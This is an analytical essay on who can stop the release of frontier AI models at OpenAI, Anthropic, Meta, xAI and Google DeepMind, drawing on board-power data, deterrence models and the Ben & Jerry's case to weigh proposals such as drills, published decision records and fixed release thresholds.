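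When DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold the London company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board. They then spent years negotiating for a more independent structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their ideas included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of its own executives.

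DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse it. Afterward, Google owned the company and paid for its computers and salaries, so the founders could only try to persuade Google or threaten to leave. Anthropic wrote the plan for its trust into its first investment documents, when investors who disliked the idea could still decline to invest.

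Google has since relied on internal councils. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets out its policy on severe risks from AI. Under the February 2025 version, DeepMind's staff prepare a response plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. Bodies such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council then review and approve the plan. These councils may well improve decisions, since their members understand the models better than most outside directors would. But Google's managers can overrule, reorganize or abolish them.

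Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis gave up daily management of the lab in August 2026 and became its chair. He told staff that the decision was his own. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. As chair, Hassabis does not head a board that can dismiss Kavukcuoglu. According to Cai's *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions.

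Hassabis once had considerable real authority. Reuters found that he had resisted some projects that might have earned Alphabet, Google's parent company, more money. He had no charter or special share, so his influence depended on his reputation and on Pichai's patience. By the summer of 2026, Google had delayed its main new model because it lagged behind rivals, and his reputation and Pichai's patience probably gave him less influence than before. At a staff meeting the day after the announcement, he and Kavukcuoglu said that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to Google.

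Google co-founder Sergey Brin has gained influence over the lab without holding an executive title. Cai's sources say he has urged staff to catch up with competitors and pushed resources toward recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. Google declined to comment. Brin's influence is informal, but he and his co-founder Larry Page hold just over half of Alphabet's votes and sit on its board. Employees therefore have good reason to treat his suggestions as instructions, while Hassabis's advice no longer has that kind of backing.

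### What directors can still do

Founders may be more willing to talk to directors who can't overrule them. In Adams and Ferreira's model of friendly boards, executives withhold information because the board might use it to take a decision away from them. Zuckerberg and Musk have little reason to fear that, so their directors could be well informed but unable to act on what they know. Or the two men might tell their directors little, because they don't need the directors' consent. We can't tell from the model which is true of either company.

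Directors still have legal duties when a founder controls the company, and shareholders have sometimes used those duties to stop a founder. In 2016 Facebook, as Meta was then called, planned to issue nonvoting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Three directors negotiated with him on behalf of the other shareholders. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, texted Zuckerberg during the talks to tell him how his arguments were being received. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Andreessen is still on the board, and Meta still counts him as independent.

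Lawsuits have also cost directors money and changed how boards work. In two settlements in 2025, shareholders won concessions that they could not have won in a vote. Current and former leaders of Meta agreed to a $190 million settlement over claims that they had failed to protect users' privacy. Alphabet settled a suit over its antitrust problems by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee for risk and compliance.

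SpaceX has made such suits harder to bring. Its bylaws send most shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court or, if another court refuses to transfer a case there, to arbitration. If shareholders bring more than three arbitration claims over the same conduct within three years, all but the first have to wait.

Directors can also resign, though a founder with most of the votes can easily fill the seat. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that two Facebook directors, Kenneth Chenault and Jeffrey Zients, had left after disagreeing with Zuckerberg about the company's governance and its handling of political content. Facebook appointed new directors, and Zuckerberg's control was unaffected. A resignation is more likely to matter if the director explains it publicly, because regulators, employees and customers can put pressure on a founder in ways that shareholders can't.

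### For and against founder control

Meta's board defends the ten-vote shares by saying they let the company focus on the long term. Zuckerberg told employees in 2019 that without voting control he would have been fired several times. In 2022 Meta's share price fell by almost two-thirds, partly because investors disliked his heavy spending on virtual reality and AI infrastructure. He kept spending, and by early 2024 the price had more than recovered. If he had not had voting control, the board might have made him stop or replaced him.

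The same protection could serve safety, because a founder who wanted to hold back a dangerous model could accept the lost revenue without worrying that investors would vote him out. Anthropic's founders use a version of this argument to justify their own 50.1%. A controlling founder can also decide quickly and is clearly responsible for the result. At OpenAI, responsibility for a bad release could fall on managers, the business's board, the Foundation's board or the safety committee, and each could blame the others.

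But a founder's voting control blocks investors who want more care as well as those who want more profit. According to The Straits Times, Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised policy issues at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Supporters of equal voting, according to Boardroom Alpha's summary, blame the ten-vote shares for failures of governance and the penalties that followed. That may be too simple, since companies without a controlling founder also ignore warnings, but Meta's investors had no way to make the board act sooner.

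The argument for founder control also weakens with time. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that a founder's special skill may fade while the founder's extra votes remain, so those votes should expire unless the other shareholders renew them. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste found that American companies with two classes of stock were at first worth more than those with one, but lost that advantage within about six to nine years of listing. Meta, which listed in 2012, is past that point. Both papers concern value to shareholders, however, and a company can serve its shareholders well while endangering other people.

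For decisions about a dangerous model, the case against founder control seems stronger the harder the harm would be to reverse. Zuckerberg could recover from a bad bet on virtual reality, but nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them. Having someone who can veto the founder's decision is most valuable when a mistake would be permanent, though that person will sometimes delay a model that was safe.

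### The structures side by side

It is often hard to tell who could refuse a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75%, so most could have improved a great deal by copying their competitors. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, and a company with a vague policy may act more carefully than one with a detailed one.

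The table therefore lists known legal powers and named bodies. Managers at every company can also hold back a model themselves.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can overrule those choosers | Who can stop a release | What information the overseers are owed | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | The board of OpenAI Group | Nobody directly; two attorneys general can go to court | The board, or the Safety and Security Committee alone | The committee's chair gets what OpenAI Group's directors get | An earlier board dismissed Altman for five days; the committee requested two delays |
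| Anthropic | The Trust elects four, the founders decide three | The board, with four votes of seven | A supermajority of stockholders, probably only with the founders | The board | The Trust can request information, with some exceptions | The Trust has elected directors but is not known to have removed any |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Nobody | The board, subject to Zuckerberg | Directors' ordinary access to company records | None known against Zuckerberg |
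| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Musk | Nobody | The board, subject to Musk | Directors' ordinary access to company records | None known against Musk |
| Google DeepMind | No independent board; Page and Brin have most votes for Alphabet's | Pichai, for the head of the lab | Alphabet's board, and Page and Brin above it | Google's management, with advice from internal councils | Councils review safety plans; Alphabet's directors have ordinary access | Hassabis stepped aside in 2026, by his account voluntarily |

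The most important practical difference is probably whether the chief executive can replace the people who might overrule him. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei could each lose a board vote and have no personal right to reverse it, though either might get it reversed by other means, as Altman did in 2023. Zuckerberg could also lose a vote, but he could then change the board to reverse it. Musk's board cannot vote him out of his job. By contrast, Pichai can replace the head of Google DeepMind without asking any outside body, which makes it harder for him to refuse a release that Google wants.

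OpenAI is also the only one of the five companies known to have a small group with the right to stop a release on its own. A worried director at Anthropic or Meta has to win over most of the board, and a worried researcher at Google DeepMind has to persuade an executive. Members of OpenAI's committee also have a specific duty to look for reasons to stop a release, whereas a general board considers safety alongside its other business.

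Some companies can weaken their safeguards with much less warning than others. xAI dropped its public benefit status with a filing that few people noticed, and Google could redesign its councils with an internal memo. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to weakening its special shares.

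## Whether a power that is rarely used keeps its force

Boards have seldom used their strongest powers over the leading AI companies. The few known uses, such as Sam Altman's brief dismissal in 2023 and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, don't show how much these powers influence the companies when boards aren't using them.

### Three readings of a quiet board

A board that can stop the release of a model may go five years without doing so. Perhaps managers know what the board would object to and fix it or drop it before the board hears about it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions.

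A power that a board rarely uses may have lost its force because managers who once respected the board's limits crossed them a few times without consequences. It may also never have had any force, because the directors had no way to enforce an order to stop or would never have voted for one.

In all three cases, the minutes show the board approving every release. The number of releases doesn't distinguish the cases either, because a cautious company and a defiant one can both launch a model every two months. The cases differ in which plans managers dropped and why, but outsiders rarely see this. The table lists evidence that could separate the three explanations.

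| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers comply in advance | Early plans are riskier than the ones that reach the board, and staff cite the board when they change them | Plans stay the same when the board loses its power or its majority |
| The power has decayed | Managers used to change plans at the board's request and now ignore similar requests | A recent request led managers to make an expensive change |
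| The power never had force | Plans looked the same before and after the board gained the power | Managers made an expensive change at any time because of the board |

All of this evidence depends on some disagreement between directors and managers. When they want the same things, they don't test the board's power, so it could be strong or weak. The most informative cases are therefore launches that managers badly wanted and the board had reason to doubt.

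Changes in a board's voting strength can also help show whether a rarely used power still affects decisions. When Jay Kreps left Anthropic's board in May 2026, the Trust's directors lost their majority, going from four of seven votes to three of six. If that majority had been restraining managers, some plans might have become bolder that summer. A researcher with access to the company's launch plans could check, though competition or a better model might also explain the change.

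### What an executive learns from silence

An executive has to guess how a quiet board would respond to a provocation, which is anything a resolute board might punish, such as launching a model before the safety committee has read the test results. In the following example, the executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the board is resolute. A resolute board acts on only 30% of provocations, because directors miss some and let others pass, while a weak board never acts.

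After n provocations without a response, the chance that the board is resolute is 0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1). Multiplying that by 30% gives the chance that the board will act next time.

| Provocations without a response | Chance that the board is resolute | Chance that it acts on the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 41% | 12.4% |
| 2 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.8% |

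The table counts provocations rather than years. If nothing has provoked the board in ten years, the executive has learned nothing from its inaction, and the chance that the board is resolute is still 50%. Even a weak board's power can therefore keep its force for a long time if executives comply in advance, because they never find out whether they needed to.

How long an unused power keeps deterring an executive depends on what the executive stands to lose. If the executive gains 1 from a successful provocation and loses 9 when the board responds, provoking the board is worthwhile only when the chance of a response is below 10%. The board can then ignore one provocation and still deter the next, but after ignoring two it no longer deters a third. If the response is dismissal and the executive loses 99, the threshold falls to 1%, and the board stops deterring the executive only after the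 tenth ignored provocation. A drastic power can therefore go unused for longer than a mild one and still deter, provided that the executive expects it to work. Altman's return in 2023 gave other chief executives a reason to doubt that it would.

Economists have studied the same problem in markets. In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a shop. The chain can share the market with the rival or start a price war that hurts them both. In the last town a price war is pointless, because there are no later rivals to deter. Rivals can work this out, so a price war in the 19th town would not deter anyone either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. In theory, the chain never fights and every rival opens. Selten called this a paradox, because he thought a sensible chain would fight early and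 that rivals would believe the threat.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson offered a solution in 1982. They assumed rivals slightly suspect that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that hates them then has a reason to fight early, since sharing the market even once would reveal that it hates them. If a rival needs a 50% chance of a price war to stay away, a suspicion of just over (1/2)ⁿ is enough to deter it when n towns remain. That is about one in a thousand with ten towns to go, and one in two in the last town.

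A new board can gain more from an early confrontation than from a late one because it has more decisions ahead of it. A weak board has the same incentive, so one show of strength doesn't prove that directors would act again when they had more to lose. Directors who expect to leave soon have less reason to accept a damaging fight for the sake of reputation.

### How rarely boards dismiss chief executives

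The best data on a rarely used board power concern dismissals. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) reports that boards of the largest American companies dismissed about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. A low rate does not necessarily mean that boards are failing to act, since a board with good judgment would keep a good chief executive.

*Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) presents a model of how often boards would be expected to dismiss chief executives. In the model, directors cannot observe a chief executive's ability. They learn about it gradually from profits and other signs, then decide whether a replacement is worth the cost. Taylor estimated how expensive dismissal would have to seem to directors to explain why they use it so rarely.

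His published summary puts the figure at $200 million or more. In The Fiscal Times he gave an average of about $1.3 billion, of which severance pay, recruitment and disruption accounted for $300 million. He attributed the other $1 billion to "entrenchment", meaning personal losses that directors bear but shareholders don't, such as losing a friend or an ally. Without entrenchment, his model predicts that boards would dismiss 13% of chief executives a year.

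This suggests that the average board was weaker than its legal powers implied. But Taylor found almost no entrenchment among the larger half of S&P 500 companies. Their boards also dismissed few people, apparently because dismissal was seldom worthwhile. A low dismissal rate can therefore come from either timid or sensible directors.

The $1 billion is also what remains after Taylor subtracts the costs he could estimate. If a dismissal might drive out most of the staff, as one might have at OpenAI, some of the board's apparent timidity would be a reasonable fear of losing them.

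Dismissals are hard to count as well. Taylor used newspaper reports and a set of rules to decide which departures were forced. Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011) points out that under such rules Eric Schmidt's move from chief executive to executive chairman of Google would not count as forced, and neither would a retirement with six months' notice. Taylor acknowledged that his method probably missed some forced departures.

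Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, avoided the problem by not trying to identify which chief executives had been forced out. They assumed that any chief executive who leaves while the company's shares are doing very well leaves for unrelated reasons, such as age. If chief executives leave more often at companies doing badly, the extra departures must be due to poor performance.

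By this method, poor performance caused between 38% and 55% of all departures, about twice the share that earlier studies classified as forced. Many of the extra cases were officially voluntary. Each year, 6.8% of chief executives left "voluntarily" at companies with the best share returns for their industry, compared with 13.7% at companies with the worst. About half of the voluntary departures in the worst group would therefore not have happened if the company had been doing well.

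Their results also suggest that a board's power to remove a chief executive may weaken less over time than it appears to. Under the usual classification, the yearly rate of forced departures falls from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% after 17 years or more. The rate of departures caused by poor performance falls much less, from 7.0% to 5.3%. Jenter and Lewellen think much of the apparent decline comes from researchers assuming that people near retirement age leave by choice.

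Boards may therefore have considerably more influence over departures than the number of dismissals suggests. Some chief executives probably resign because they expect the board to act. Others may be tired of running a failing company, and the method doesn't distinguish between the two groups. It also measures performance by share price, which directors can check every day. They have no comparable figure for safety, so a board that reacts quickly to falling shares might still overlook a dangerous model.

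Boards can also become stricter without gaining any new legal power. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* uses its own scoring system to judge how likely it is that a chief executive was forced out by the board. By that measure, forced departures rose from 18.7% of all chief executive departures in 2017 to 36.8% in 2018. The publisher attributes the rise partly to a new intolerance of misconduct after the MeToo movement. If that is right, boards' power to remove chief executives looked weak in 2017 because directors were less willing to use it.

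### Presidents who threaten a veto

American presidents provide better evidence of compliance in advance, because they often threaten vetoes publicly. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the political scientist Charles Cameron studied the public bills that Congress sent to presidents between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed about 430 of more than 17,000, or roughly 2.5%. That rate alone could understate the veto's influence.

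Cameron then separated the bills by importance and by which party controlled Congress. Presidents rarely vetoed bills or threatened to when their own party was in control. When the other party controlled Congress, they vetoed about one in five of the most important bills and threatened to veto many more. Congress usually made concessions after a threat, and the larger the concession, the less likely the president was to veto the bill.

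Cameron's comparison separates cases where vetoes are rare because the president and Congress agree from cases where they are rare because the two sides bargain. When both belong to the same party, few vetoes may mean only that they want similar laws. When they disagree, veto threats and the resulting changes to bills are evidence of influence that a count of vetoes would miss.

A safety committee's power to delay a release resembles a presidential veto more closely than the power to dismiss a chief executive does. A president can veto one bill partly to improve the terms of the next. The committee can also use its power repeatedly, on one model at a time, and let the managers come back with a better version. A board that dismisses a chief executive ends its relationship with the person whose behavior it wanted to change and has to start again with someone new.

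But presidents make their threats in public, so researchers can compare the original bill, the threat and the final law. OpenAI has not published the plans that its safety committee questioned, so nobody outside the company can check whether managers made concessions. A president's veto also stands unless two-thirds of each house votes to override it. A board has less reason to be confident that its decision will hold, because employees can threaten to leave for a rival company.

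### Ben & Jerry's after twenty quiet years

The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's avoided open conflict with its owner, Unilever, for about twenty years. Later lawsuits revealed some of what happened in private. Fried and Reiter reconstruct the story from court filings, the merger documents and press reports. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.

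Under the 2000 merger agreement, Unilever controlled the company's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive. The board had eleven seats, nine of them for independent directors who chose their own colleagues and successors. These directors were responsible for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with the "essential integrity" of the brand. A licensing decision could involve both the brand and operations, so Unilever and the independent directors could each claim authority over it.

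In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board's later court complaint, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. Outsiders would have seen nothing change. The account suggests that the directors influenced even operations, though it comes from a lawsuit in which they wanted to show how much their powers mattered. They considered suing Unilever at times but did not sue until 2022.

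In July 2020 the board of Ben & Jerry's told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, who held the Israeli license, kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law did not let him serve some places and refuse others. A year later the company announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive also promised, against the directors' wishes, that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

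At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, though it had also just published disappointing results. Zinger, whose license the directors had tried to end, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the business in Israel and the settlements, with the right to sell under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

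The directors sued Unilever the following month. In the settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides then quarreled over those promises, and the directors sued again in 2024.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, limited independent directors to nine years' service, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

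These directors seem to have won at least one serious dispute in private, so their power had not simply decayed through disuse. But private compromises never showed who would win an open fight, so both sides could overestimate their strength. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may not have understood the limits of their power, or may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Once Unilever had found a way around them, they had much less to bargain with.

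### Whether independent guardians do too much

More broadly, Fried and Reiter argue that "self-appointed mission guardians" can do too much as well as too little. These are people who choose their own successors and can put a social mission ahead of investors' wishes. Critics usually say that guardians do too little, because founders, employees and investors all press them to favor profit, and Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen.

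One argument is that nobody can easily measure whether a company has benefited humanity, so nobody can reward the guardians of its mission for doing their job well. If investors can't replace the guardians either, little prevents the guardians from acting on bad judgment. They may then both harm investors and defeat their own mission.

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They left out Hershey, whose controlling trust uses the company's profits to support a school, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, whose controlling foundation depends on the company's profits to fund research and charity. Those guardians want the business to make money, so they have much less reason to fight its investors.

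Of the three companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI gave investors no way to remove the guardians, and both had a public crisis. Two cases are too few to establish how often such boards fail. Even if each had only a 22% chance of a crisis, both would have one about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). Crises also seem less frequent when measured against years of operation. Ben & Jerry's directors lasted 21 years before their crisis, and OpenAI's lasted about four after the company first took investors' money in 2019, which makes two crises in about 25 years.

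OpenAI is also an imperfect example of guardians defeating their own mission. In Fried and Reiter's account, the directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety, he returned, and safety-minded researchers, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, later left to start competing companies. But the law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other motives but say the damage was the same. However, Sutskever and Murati might have left anyway, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have been under a different chief executive.

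Ben & Jerry's fits better, but it also supports the opposite diagnosis, that the directors had too little power. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames a structure that left the subsidiary exposed to an unchecked parent company. Both accounts are partly right. The directors could cost Unilever a great deal of money but could not stop it from selling the Israeli business. With more power they might have achieved their aim, but Unilever's investors might have lost even more.

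Fried and Reiter think Anthropic may have avoided a crisis because a supermajority of its stockholders can override the Trust, though they also mention the company's youth and the particular people in charge as possible reasons. Stockholders are not known to have used the override. It may restrain the trustees, or the trustees may never have wanted to do anything it would prevent, and the same uncertainty applies to a board that rarely uses its powers.

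Fried and Reiter's argument is more convincing as a warning about how boards change over time. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will cause another crisis soon, but they expect the risk to grow as people and circumstances change. Even twenty years without a crisis under one group of directors is weak evidence of how the next group will act. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had sat on its old board, and few people in 2000 would have expected their successors to fight Unilever over Israel.

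### Keeping a stop believable without using it

An untested power can mislead both the people who hold it and the people it is supposed to restrain. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop an AI system is "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. It calls on AI companies to publish who holds the power, when it took effect, some measurable results, and either an independently observed test or an admission that there has been none. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

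Outsiders cannot know whether a board has the power it claims until someone tests it, but the claim alone may lead an executive to obey. Counting the releases a board has stopped would miss that effect. The count could also mislead, because a committee that stops many releases may be alert, or it may be dealing with managers who keep sending it unsafe models.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this objection and prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. That measure is better, but it still misses cases where a manager drops a risky plan before anyone can challenge it. To find those cases, an evaluator would have to compare early plans with final ones and ask staff why the plans changed.

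Disuse can also be a sign that a power isn't working. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its milder powers, but never its strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. When the harm that a power should prevent happens anyway, it is hard to argue that the power was effective without being used.

#### Drills

A committee could test its power by ordering a pause on a minor release, or by rehearsing an order to withdraw a model in use. An outside observer would record how long the staff took to obey and whether anyone argued about who could give the order. There is little evidence on how well such drills would work at AI companies, but they could expose faults such as an unclear contract or a missing technical control.

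A drill provides less evidence about whether directors would stop an expensive launch. Suppose an executive thinks there is a 50% chance that the board would order a stop and a 60% chance that the order would take effect in time. The overall chance of being stopped is then 30%. A successful drill might raise the 60% to 90%, and the overall chance to 45%, without changing the executive's view of whether the directors would dare to give the order.

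Boards can keep an emergency succession plan, which most companies need anyway in case the chief executive falls ill. A plan that names a willing successor and assigns someone to call the main investors would also make a dismissal less likely to be reversed. The board could prepare this plan without threatening anyone, whereas rehearsing a dismissal would cause alarm.

#### Published decision records

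*Who Can Say No?* proposes that companies record who supplied the evidence for an important decision, who challenged it, who made it, whether it was still reversible and what happened afterward. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely.

Such records would show whether a board that rarely intervened had reason to. A list of approved releases doesn't distinguish a board that ignored five warnings from one that received none in five years, but these summaries would. Companies could still manipulate the records by writing down objections after a decision, when they could no longer affect it. Managers might also include unwanted features in a first draft so that they can remove them and appear responsive. Executives who expect publication may tell directors less, which is a reason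 to delay publishing some summaries.

#### Thresholds fixed in advance

A board can also announce in advance what would make it stop a release. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The exchange sets the rule while markets are calm, so traders don't have to guess whether its managers will be willing to act when prices fall.

A clear threshold makes a board's inaction more damaging to its reputation. In the earlier example, a resolute board acted on only 30% of provocations, so one lapse lowered the executive's belief that the board was resolute from 50% to 41%. If a resolute board would act on 95% of threshold crossings, one lapse lowers that belief from 50% to about 5%. The directors therefore have a stronger reason to act, but they can make few exceptions without losing their reputation for resolve.

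A company may be tempted to change a rule rather than follow it. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, which shows that a company can withdraw a promise before having to keep it. Thresholds are also harder to set for AI models than for share prices. Anyone can look up a share price, but assessing a model's danger depends on tests that the company may have designed itself, and managers can adjust a model until it just passes.

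Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a threshold that is easier to check. Before starting the next major step, a company would have to finish specified tests, investigate serious incidents, and resolve the remaining uncertainties or explicitly accept them. It would also publish how long the model took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A growing gap would be a sign that the reviewers were falling behind.

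An outsider can more easily tell whether a review is finished than whether a model is safe. But reviewers can finish on time and still be wrong, as the proposal acknowledges. A board would do better to treat the threshold as a minimum and keep the right to stop a model that meets it, a right that OpenAI's committee has.
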